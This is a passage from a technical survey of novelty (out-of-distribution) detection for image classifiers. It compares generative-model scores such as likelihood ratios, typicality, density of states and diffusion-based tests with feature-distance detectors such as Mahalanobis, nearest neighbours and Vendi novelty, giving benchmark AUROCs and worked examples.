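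They measured how far an image's hidden vector lay from the average vector of each class and rejected images at extreme distances, rather than using p(x). For the standard classifier, they used the last-layer features as the hidden vector. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each network rejected after training on FashionMNIST, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images.

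| Unfamiliar images | Standard, entropy | Standard, distance | Without decoder, distance | With decoder, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 38% | 63% | 67% | 91% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 49% | 77% | 85% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 24% | 39% | 47% | 93% |
| SVHN house numbers | 18% | 31% | 32% | 89% |

The decoder made a large difference for three of the four collections, plausibly because the network can't reconstruct an image unless the hidden vector keeps details that classification alone would discard. The decoder helped much less when Mundt and colleagues scored images by the entropy of the class probabilities, and on the Japanese characters it made that score worse.

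Other results weaken the case that a generative model is needed. Among networks trained on MNIST, the one without a decoder rejected 99.5% of the Japanese characters, and the one with a decoder rejected 99.0%. For networks trained on clothing, averaging predictions over random dropout narrowed the gap. The network without a decoder then rejected 82% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 97% for the generative one, and the two were about equal on digits and Japanese characters. Mundt and colleagues trained only on clothing, handwritten digits and house numbers, and the unfamiliar images always came from a different dataset, so their experiment doesn't show whether a generative model trained on some animals would reject others.

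In *Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also build class information into the hidden vectors by making the vectors follow a different Gaussian for each class.

Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, fitted a Gaussian for each class to a representation computed from a trained network's logits instead of to pixels. With a ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, almost the same as the original network's. Thresholds that rejected 4.1% of CIFAR-10 test photographs also rejected 98.4% of house numbers. Logits contain little besides information about the label, whereas the label is a negligible part of what a model of pixels has to describe. Like any score based on logits, though, this one misses new objects whose logits resemble those of the training classes.

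### Diffusion models as classifiers

To use a diffusion model as a classifier, a program adds noise to an image and has the network predict that noise given each possible label. The program then picks the label with the smallest average error. This error serves as a proxy for a bound on log p(x|y), so the method is a generative classifier in the same sense as the flows and VAEs.

*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can have both good likelihood and high accuracy. Its diffusion-type model, which computes a likelihood for each class, classified 95.04% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly at 3.11 bits per dimension. A comparable ordinary network reached 95.42%. The model is a single network that receives the label as an extra input, because separate networks for each class would each have had only a tenth of the data and would have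 overfitted. So although likelihood training often neglects classes because labels have little effect on the likelihood, a model can still learn them.

The model also gave blends of two photographs lower likelihood than the originals, the opposite of what Fetaya and colleagues found with flows. This is progress, since blends are a kind of unfamiliar input, but the classifier still wasn't robust. When Zimmermann and colleagues slightly changed 216 test images to mislead it, it misclassified every one. On damaged photographs, it did better than the ordinary network only when the damage included noise, which diffusion models are trained to remove.

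More recent diffusion classifiers do better on familiar classes in new settings. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared generative and ordinary classifiers on five such benchmarks, using diffusion models for the four with images. The generative classifiers did best on all five. For example, on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, the diffusion classifier was 90.8% accurate and the standard one 78.3%. Li, Kumar and Pathak suggest that a model of the whole image can't rely on a few convenient cues, as an ordinary classifier can. They call these tests out-of-distribution, but every input belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, so the tests don't measure whether it can reject unfamiliar classes.

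Modelling the whole image can also make a classifier too sensitive to the background. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2, a model that generates images from text. Changing the background of ImageNet photographs reduced its accuracy far more than that of OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The diffusion classifier was also more easily misled than OpenCLIP when a caption was wrong about a small object in a scene dominated by a larger one. It adds up errors over the entire image, so large regions can outweigh the object that matters. A likelihood threshold has the same problem with digits on photographic backgrounds.

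### Do diffusion classifiers reject new classes?

Generative classifiers that are highly accurate beyond handwritten digits do not yet reliably reject inputs from outside the known classes. A diffusion classifier, like a softmax, can assign high probability to such an input, because the formula in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) also divides each class's score by the sum over the known classes.

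A system could instead reject an image when even its smallest error is large. This works only if the model is worse at removing noise from unfamiliar images, and often it isn't. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) notes that diffusion models may reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better. The ImageNet diffusion model that Li and colleagues tested on close-ups of textures had this problem. Noise removal depends heavily on edges and surfaces, which unfamiliar objects share with familiar ones.

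Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, tie the score to the prediction. Their diffusion model estimates the joint likelihood of an input and the output that a separate network predicts for it:

$$\log p(x,y_{\text{pred}})=\log p(x)+\log p(y_{\text{pred}}\mid x)$$

They report that this score correlated strongly with prediction error in all their tests. Most of the tests predicted physical quantities such as fluid flow or humidity, but they also included image classification. The second term can carry a lot of information when the output is a whole map of humidity. But with only ten possible labels, the arithmetic of Fetaya and colleagues applies again, and the second term is small unless the model assigns the label an extremely low probability. Rejection then depends mostly on p(x).

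## Which other signals from a generative model detect novelty better?

Generative models often assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to their training images, so researchers have proposed several scores that correct the likelihood or replace it with another quantity from the model. Many of these scores avoid the best-known failure, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigns higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to the photographs. They help much less when the unfamiliar images are also ordinary photographs.

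### Subtracting a background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue that an image's background can dominate its likelihood. They trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST clothing and found that likelihood rose with the share of black pixels in an image (correlation 0.85). Images of digits have a larger share of black pixels than images of clothing, so they got higher likelihoods.

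Their remedy is a second model of the same design, trained on corrupted copies of the training images. The corruption replaces a random share of the pixel values, usually 10% to 20%, which destroys the objects but preserves general properties such as the amount of black. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and a low value indicates novelty:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

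Suppose both models use 0.1 bits for each black pixel. For each other pixel, the main model uses 3 bits in a garment and 5 in a digit, while the background model uses 5 in either. A garment with 400 black pixels and 384 others takes 1,192 bits under the main model and 1,960 under the background model, so its score is the difference, 768. A digit with 650 black pixels and 134 others takes 735 bits under both, so its score is zero, even though its likelihood under the main model is higher than the garment's.

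The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits, and from 0.095 to 0.93 for a CIFAR-10 model tested on house numbers. The ratio also partly addresses the objection by Li and colleagues that novelty depends on how *p*(*x* | OOD) compares with *p*(*x* | ID), because the background model substitutes for the missing density of novel inputs.

In a harder test, Ren and colleagues trained a model on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The ratio had the highest AUROC, 0.755, which means it still misranked about a quarter of pairs made up of one fragment from a known class and one from a new class. An ensemble of twenty classifiers reached 0.695, softmax confidence 0.634 and likelihood 0.626.

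The first of two difficulties that limit the method is choosing the background model. Ren and colleagues picked its settings using a separate set of unfamiliar data, such as notMNIST letters for the clothing model, though they show that simulated unfamiliar data can also work. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, likewise objects that users first have to find out the background statistics of their data.

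Second, subtraction can make detection worse. *Resultant* (2024) shows that it widens the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs only if the background model gives the unfamiliar ones higher likelihood than the familiar ones. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Morningstar, Ham and colleagues tested subtraction with other kinds of model, using a fixed corruption rate of 15%. With Glow, the AUROC for house numbers stayed at 0.064. With a VAE trained on MNIST, the AUROC for Omniglot characters fell from 1.000 to 0.470. They suggest that subtraction may suit autoregressive models better because these score each pixel separately.

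### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor in place of the background model. If *L*(*x*) is the compressed size of an image in bits per dimension, their score is

$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

and a high value indicates novelty. This is also a likelihood ratio if one treats the compressor as a very general model that gives an image of *b* compressed bits a probability of 2⁻ᵇ. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the generative model and 4.5 when compressed, for a score of −1.0. A house number that takes 2.4 and 2.6 scores −0.2, so it looks more novel despite its higher likelihood.

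The method needs no unfamiliar data and no extra training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and the FLIF compressor, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.001 to 1.000 for Omniglot characters. But the results can depend heavily on the compressor. When a model trained on clothing images was tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

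On CIFAR-100 photographs, the AUROC was 0.736, but this overstates how well the score detects new classes, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the model's training images. Even new CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.618 in that comparison. With PixelCNN++, the AUROCs were 0.535 for CIFAR-100 and 0.514 for new CIFAR-10 photographs, so the score barely distinguished new classes from new photographs of the old ones.

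### Rejecting unusually high likelihood

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues follows from their argument that an image can be atypical because its likelihood is too high. It takes a batch of *M* images and rejects the whole batch if

$$\left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|>\epsilon$$

where *Ĥ* is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set ε, they draw many batches from held-out familiar images and choose the value that 99% of those batches stay within.

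Larger batches make the test far more sensitive. Suppose the negative log-likelihood of familiar images has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and that of unfamiliar images has a mean of 85. A single value of 85 is only 1.5 standard deviations below the familiar mean. But the average of 25 familiar images has a standard deviation of 2, so an average of 85 would be 7.5 standard deviations below it. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while rejecting about 1% of familiar batches. (Serrà and colleagues list the 0.42 in a table of AUROCs, but it is a rejection rate.) It rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches with 150 images in each.

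When a classifier receives one image at a time, the next 25 may not come from the same source. For single images, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.870 on house numbers. The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have the same likelihoods, as CelebA faces and CIFAR-10 photographs did under a Glow model trained on the faces.

Morningstar and colleagues found that those two collections differ in other ways. Suppose the two parts of a flow's log-likelihood (the transformed image's log density and the log determinant) are typically −60 and −40 for familiar images. An unfamiliar image with −20 and −80 has the same total but two unusual parts. Their method, density of states estimation, therefore measures several statistics *T*ⱼ of each image and asks how common each value is among the training images:

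$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_j\log \hat q_j\big(T_j(x)\big)$$

Each *q̂*ⱼ is a smoothed histogram of one statistic, and a low score indicates novelty. The method uses three statistics for flows (the log-likelihood and its two parts) and five for VAEs. It works with an already trained model and needs no unfamiliar data.

For the face model tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.404 with likelihood, 0.634 with typicality and 0.861 with density of states. Applying a one-class support vector machine to the statistics jointly raised the AUROC to 0.949. For a CIFAR-10 model, density of states scored 0.973 on house numbers but only 0.569 on CIFAR-100.

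### Refitting the model to the test image

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) found that several corrections work poorly with VAEs. Under a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.265 on house numbers, and the compressed-size score had an AUROC of 0.032 on random noise, which raw likelihood detected perfectly. The compressed-size score subtracts an image's compressed size, which is large for noise because noise doesn't compress. Glow's likelihoods for noise and photographs differ by 5.33 bits per dimension, enough to outweigh this subtraction, but the VAE's differ by only 1.86.

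For their own score, they keep the VAE's decoder fixed and adjust the encoder's proposed distribution *q* for the test image until the likelihood bound ℒ stops improving. The regret is the improvement:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\max_q \mathcal{L}(x;q)-\mathcal{L}(x;q_\phi)$$

The encoder learned during training to make good proposals for familiar images, so these should gain little, and unfamiliar images should gain more. The AUROC rose from 0.193 to 0.875 for house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model, and from 0.201 to 0.988 for digits under a clothing model. It was 0.714 for CelebA faces.

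The method requires an optimisation for every test image, which took less than 0.3 seconds on average. It also depends on keeping the decoder fixed. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted both the encoder and the decoder, the AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.195, because the VAE could then fit almost any single image.

Another approach trains several generative models and subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean, on the theory that the models disagree more about unfamiliar images. Results for this score, called WAIC, have not replicated well. The original paper reported an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting house numbers with models trained on CIFAR-10, but Morningstar and colleagues measured 0.143 with five Glow models.

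### Restoring images from noise

An autoencoder detects novelty only if its compressed code is the right size, since a large code lets it restore unfamiliar images too. Graham, Nachev and colleagues avoid choosing a size by using a diffusion model (*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, 2022). They add noise to the test image at 100 different levels, have the model restore each version, and compare the results with the original. More noise leaves less of the original to copy, so the model has to rely more on what it learned in training.

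They measure each difference *d* in two ways, by squared pixel error and by a distance between features of the classifier AlexNet. They then express each one relative to its mean μ and standard deviation σ on held-out familiar images, and average all 200:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{t}\sum_{m}\frac{d_m(x,\hat x_t)-\mu_{m,t}}{\sigma_{m,t}}$$

The diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979 and faces with an AUROC of 0.685. Restoring from a single noise level and measuring only pixel error gave 0.378 and 0.602. The two methods differ in both the number of noise levels and the distance measure, so AlexNet's features may account for some of the gain. The full procedure takes 5,050 evaluations of the model per image to restore all 100 versions.

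Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, look at the path from an image to noise instead. A diffusion model predicts the noise ε in an image at each step *t*, and these predictions also define a path that turns the image into noise without adding any randomness. Heng and colleagues measure how fast the path moves and how much it bends:

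$$\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\partial_t\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2}$$

They then check how common the test image's value is among familiar images. The diffusion model doesn't need to be trained on those images. When it was trained on ImageNet, the first measure separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.856, and the second with 0.965. The likelihood bound of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.091.

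The theoretical case for these measures is incomplete. Heng and colleagues show, for an example with two Gaussian collections, that both measures are proportional to the distance of a collection's centre from the origin. They conclude that collections farther apart should be easier to separate. But collections centred at 5 and −5 are far apart and equally distant from the origin, so each measure would have the same value for both.

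One pretrained model can serve many image collections, but other kinds of data may lack a suitable one. Applying the method to scientific data required training diffusion models from scratch in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026). The paper also argues that related generators trained by flow matching can give unfamiliar inputs straight paths that look just like those of valid data. Its method changes the training so that the two sets of paths differ.

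### Testing whether the noise is really noise

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) also uses a model trained by flow matching, but examines where the path ends. Its continuous normalizing flow gradually turns a vector of Gaussian noise into an image, and running it backwards turns an image into a vector *z*. A perfect flow run backwards would turn the familiar distribution into exactly Gaussian noise. The 3,072 numbers in *z* for a CIFAR-10 image should then look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and that is enough numbers to test a single image.

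The first statistic, due to Anderson and Darling, checks whether the numbers have the right bell-shaped distribution. It sorts them from *z*₍₁₎ to *z*₍D₎ and compares them with Φ, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below *z*:

$$S_{AD}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)})+\ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big]$$

Its average for true Gaussian noise is 1. Its value is about 3,100 for the vector whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1, even though that vector has a typical density.

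This statistic ignores the order of the numbers. Sorting a vector of real noise from lowest to highest wouldn't change it, although neighbouring numbers would then be almost equal. The second statistic therefore looks for correlation. A Fourier transform splits the vector into frequencies, and the statistic is the standard deviation of their power divided by the mean:

$$S_{CV}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{power}}}{\mu_{\text{power}}}$$

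For uncorrelated Gaussian noise, this value is close to 1. A repeating pattern raises it by concentrating power in a few frequencies. If there were only eight frequencies and one held all the power, the value would be 2.65.

Bomatter and colleagues combine the two statistics by converting each into the share of held-out familiar images with an equal or lower value, then using the larger share as the image's score. An image that exceeds 60% of familiar images on the first statistic and 99% on the second scores 0.99.

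If a perfect flow maps a collection of images to something other than Gaussian noise, the collection must differ from the familiar one. But a single unfamiliar image can still map to a vector that passes both tests, because they check for only two of the many ways numbers can differ from independent Gaussian draws.

The methods so far make different demands on the user:

| Score | Unfamiliar data | Extra models | Work per test image |
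|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | To choose settings (may be simulated) | Background model | Two likelihoods |
| Compressed size | None | None, but needs a compressor | One likelihood, one compression |
| Typicality | None | None | One likelihood |
| Density of states | None | Small density estimators | One likelihood and its parts |
| Likelihood regret | None | None | Two likelihood estimates and an optimisation |
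| WAIC | None | Usually four more generators | Five likelihoods |
| Diffusion reconstruction | None | AlexNet | 5,050 model evaluations |
| Diffusion path | None | Small density estimator | One path to noise |
| Noise test | None | None | One path to noise |

### The 2026 comparison

Bomatter and colleagues compared six scores using flows of the same design. They trained one flow on each training collection, and four more for each WAIC ensemble. They shrank the faces to the size of the other images, because enlarging small images can blur them and make detection trivial. The table gives AUROCs.

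| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Compressed size | WAIC | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
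| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

The noise test did best on every pair except house numbers against faces, where raw likelihood was already nearly perfect. The test was weakest on faces under the CIFAR-10 model, where it ranked a CIFAR-10 photograph as more novel than a face about a third of the time, although CIFAR-10 has no class for people.

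Density of states scored only 0.432 on that pair, compared with 0.976 in the original experiments by Morningstar and colleagues. Raw likelihood also scored much lower, at 0.496 compared with 0.914, so much of the discrepancy probably comes from the models or how the images were prepared rather than from the score.

Subtracting the compressed size lowered the face model's AUROC on house numbers from 0.179 to 0.077. This is hard to explain, because house numbers compress better than most photographs, so the subtraction should have made them look more novel. Bomatter and colleagues report the result as a severe failure of the method but don't identify a cause.

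The comparison leaves out the likelihood ratio, likelihood regret and both diffusion methods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Graham and colleagues reported slightly higher AUROCs than the noise test on both unfamiliar datasets (0.979 and 0.685), but they used a different model and much more computation. The comparison also leaves out CIFAR-100, where density of states and typicality had failed.

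Bomatter and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 flow on photographs with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression artefacts. The average AUROC was 0.85 for the noise test, 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. The noise test's lowest score was 0.60, on photographs with reduced contrast, where density of states scored 0.70. The damaged photographs still show objects from the training classes, so these results measure sensitivity to image quality, not to new objects.

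### Constant backgrounds

The noise test fails on some images with large areas of a single colour. When Bomatter and colleagues displayed the noise vectors as pictures, the outlines of these areas were still visible. The numbers in these vectors didn't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the Anderson–Darling statistic was very high.

This happened with CIFAR-10 photographs as well as house numbers, so the detector can reject a familiar photograph because it has a plain background. An exact flow would map nearly all familiar images to ordinary noise, so the fault is in the trained model. Bomatter and colleagues suspect the network design, a U-Net, and leave a remedy to future work. They didn't test MNIST or Omniglot, where almost every image has a constant background, so the method's results on photographs may not carry over to handwritten characters.

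### What the false-positive guarantee covers

Bomatter and colleagues prove that a user can control the false-positive rate, by which they mean the share of familiar images that the detector rejects. (FPR@95, by contrast, counts unfamiliar images that it accepts.) The user splits *n* held-out familiar images into two halves. The first half converts the two statistics into shares, and the second half sets the threshold that rejects a chosen share α. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of held-out images, the true rejection rate is at most

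$$\alpha+\frac{4\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)}+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 5,000 held-out images, a target rejection rate of 5% and δ = 0.05, the bound is 19.6%. Lowering it to 6% takes about a million images. In practice, the rejection rate on CIFAR-10 test photographs was far below the bound and close to the target.

The guarantee holds even if the flow is a poor model, because the threshold comes from the scores the flow produces. But it requires future familiar images to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Like any threshold set on familiar images alone, this one doesn't limit how many novel images the detector accepts. A detector that assigned scores at random could meet the same target and still accept 95% of novel images.

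Bomatter and colleagues analyse missed novel images only in the case where novel images map to Gaussian noise with the wrong variance. The rate of misses then depends mainly on how well the Anderson–Darling statistic detects the wrong variance, because scale doesn't affect the correlation statistic.

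## Can novelty be detected without a generative model?

Scores from generative models work worst when familiar and unfamiliar images are both ordinary photographs. A detector can instead compare a classifier's feature vector for a new image (the activations in the last layer before the logits) with its feature vectors for the training images. Developers can also train the classifier differently, so that it is less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

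### Distance to the class means

The best-known feature distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues used for this purpose in 2018. The developer averages the feature vectors *z* of each training class to get a mean μ_c, and computes one covariance matrix Σ for how the vectors spread around their class means. An image's novelty is its squared distance to the nearest mean:

$$D^2(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

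The inverse matrix scales each direction relative to its usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class mean is (0, 0). The point (4, 0) has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4, and (0, 2) has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16. The second point therefore counts as more novel, although its ordinary distance from the mean is half as large.

This score is itself a density. If the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian with covariance Σ, then

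$$\log p(z\mid c)=-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi\Sigma)$$

The last term is the same for every image and every class, so ranking images by distance is equivalent to ranking them by their density under the best-fitting class. In the example, the density is about 400 times higher at (4, 0) than at (0, 2). Li and colleagues therefore describe the Mahalanobis detector as a generative model of the features. Unlike a flow or a VAE fitted to pixels, it models the density of features. A ResNet-50 reduces each photograph to 2,048 features that help to tell the classes apart, so the Gaussians don't have to account for every pixel of the background.

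In 2021, Ren and colleagues modified the method by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training vectors together, much as their earlier likelihood ratio subtracts a background model's log-likelihood. In 2025, Mueller and Hein proposed Mahalanobis++, which rescales every feature vector to length one before fitting the Gaussians.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms an ellipsoidal cloud. Yiyou Sun and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2022. Their detector also rescales the vectors to length one, then measures the distance to the *k*-th nearest training vector:

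$$r_k(x)=\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z_{(k)}}{\lVert z_{(k)}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Suppose the new image has the vector (3, 4) and three training images have (8, 6), (0, 5) and (10, 0). Scaled to length 1, the new image's vector becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the training vectors become (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The distances from the new image to the training images are 0.28, 0.63 and 0.89, so with *k* = 2 the score is the second smallest, 0.63. A larger *k* makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image.

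Like distances between pixels, these distances are closely related to density. Their main drawback is the storage and search they require. For a ResNet-50, the vectors of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs take up more than ten gigabytes, while a thousand class means and one covariance matrix take up about 25 megabytes.

### Two detectors from 2026

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much a new image would add to the diversity of a class. Their measure, the Vendi score, works roughly like a count of distinct items. For *N* feature vectors of length one, the version they use for classes is

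$$\mathrm{VS}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2},\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{N}$$

VS is 1 for two identical vectors and 2 for two perpendicular ones. An image's novelty for a class is the increase in log VS when its vector joins the class. If the class consists of two identical vectors, adding a third copy leaves VS at 1, so the novelty is zero. Adding a perpendicular vector instead raises VS to 1.8, so the novelty is 0.59.

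The detector calculates this for the classes with the highest softmax probabilities, gives more weight to more probable classes, and can subtract a similar term for the whole training set. It therefore combines feature similarity with the classifier's predictions. To save time, it keeps only the main direction of each class's vectors.

For each of three training sets, the table gives the average AUROC over several unfamiliar collections. It also gives separate AUROCs for two of the collections tested against ImageNet. The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks. SSB-Hard contains classes that resemble those of ImageNet. The Mahalanobis row includes both later changes.

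| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | ImageNet, SSB-Hard only | ImageNet, Textures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.817 | 0.709 | 0.836 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.791 | 0.575 | 0.937 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.914 | 0.816 | 0.868 | 0.726 | 0.893 |
| Vendi novelty | 0.931 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.752 | 0.920 |

Vendi novelty has the highest average AUROC on all three training sets. On ImageNet, its FPR@95 is 39.0%, compared with 45.1% for the Mahalanobis score, a relative reduction of 13%. The ImageNet advantage seems to come mostly from the softmax weights. When Pasarkar and Dieng gave the Mahalanobis score the same weights, its average AUROC rose to 0.883, almost equal to Vendi novelty's 0.885.

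Vendi novelty is much faster, though. With a ResNet-50, it took 0.78 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the classifier, while the Mahalanobis score took 64.66 milliseconds. Vendi novelty also worked as well with 1% of the ImageNet training data as with all of it.

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine both distances. They measure nearest-neighbour distance *r* between rescaled last-layer vectors, and Mahalanobis distance *m* on different features, the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer. Rescaling removes the length of a feature vector, and the extreme values restore some of that information. The combined score is high for familiar images:

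$$-\sqrt{n}\,\log r+\log\frac{e^{-m^2/2}}{\sqrt{\det(2\pi M')}}$$

Here *n* is the number of features and *M′* is their covariance matrix with a constant added to the diagonal to keep the inverse stable. The second term is again a Gaussian log density. The table compares the combination with nearest neighbours alone on the benchmark's similar ("near") and dissimilar ("far") collections.

| Training set | Near, neighbours | Near, COMBOOD | Far, neighbours | Far, COMBOOD |
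|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.965 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

The combination helps mainly with dissimilar images, and on CIFAR-100 it makes detection of similar images slightly worse. In a separate test on 500 document images, it reduced errors from 79 to 39.

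Together, the two papers also show how much the changes to the Mahalanobis distance matter. With the benchmark's ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Rajasekaran and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.586 for the original version on two collections of similar images. Pasarkar and Dieng's figures for the later version average 0.898 on the same collections.

### When the features don't separate new classes

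Distance in feature space can only detect differences that the features preserve. That is why the Mahalanobis distance barely beat guessing (an AUROC of 0.537) when Li and colleagues used it to detect dogs with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of its own test images correctly, so poor training doesn't explain the result.

A network with only three classes is an extreme case, but Li and colleagues identify a second problem that also affects large networks. Even if some features separate a new class from the old ones, the detector has no information about which features those are. Suppose there are 100 independent features with variance 1, and a new class differs from the old ones in only one of them, by four standard deviations. That feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.995. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all 100, and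 random variation in the other 99 lowers the AUROC to about 0.77.

Li and colleagues measured this effect in four ImageNet networks by keeping only 32 to 256 directions in feature space, using the unfamiliar images to choose both the directions and how many to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the choice did not carry over to other tests. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist, so a developer who doesn't know what novel inputs will look like can't choose the directions in advance. Subtracting an overall Gaussian requires only familiar images, but it helped little or not at all with vision transformers.

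Both problems shrink slowly as models get larger. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, every detector that Li and colleagues tried did worse on ImageNet-OOD than a linear classifier they trained on examples of the unfamiliar classes. That classifier was itself more than five AUROC points short of a perfect score.

They also expected little from combining features with softmax confidence. In their tests, adding the two scores helped on Textures but not consistently on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The later results for Vendi novelty give more support for combining them, but show the same difficulty with similar classes. Vendi novelty improved on softmax confidence by 0.084 on Textures and 0.042 on SSB-Hard, but by only 0.002 for a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10.

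### Disagreement between networks

Ensembles and Bayesian methods use several versions of a classifier and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. A Bayesian method describes a whole distribution of plausible network weights, and an ensemble approximates it with a few separately trained networks. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+\mathcal{I}(y;\theta)$$

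The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the sum of the individual networks' average entropy and a term that measures their disagreement, called epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both assign 50% to cat and 50% to dog, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one network instead assigns 90% to cat and the other assigns 10%, the average is still 50%, but 0.53 bits come from disagreement. The split can therefore distinguish a blurred photograph of a cat or dog from an image on which the networks' predictions conflict.

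Li and colleagues object that this disagreement is about which familiar label is right, and that it shrinks as the training set grows. They found that detection got worse with more data, but their test varied only the last layer, on top of fixed features from a ResNet-18. It didn't measure the disagreement that can arise when separately trained networks learn different features.

Bayesian methods can reduce confidence far from the training data. But Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that these methods don't guarantee the right level of confidence there. A more elaborate Bayesian method does fix confidence on distant inputs, but they consider its detection of nearby inputs an afterthought.

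### Training on noise

Instead of adding a detector, Hein and colleagues changed the classifier's training. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a penalty for confidence on noise images *u*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p(y_i\mid x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_k\,\log p(k\mid u)\Big]$$

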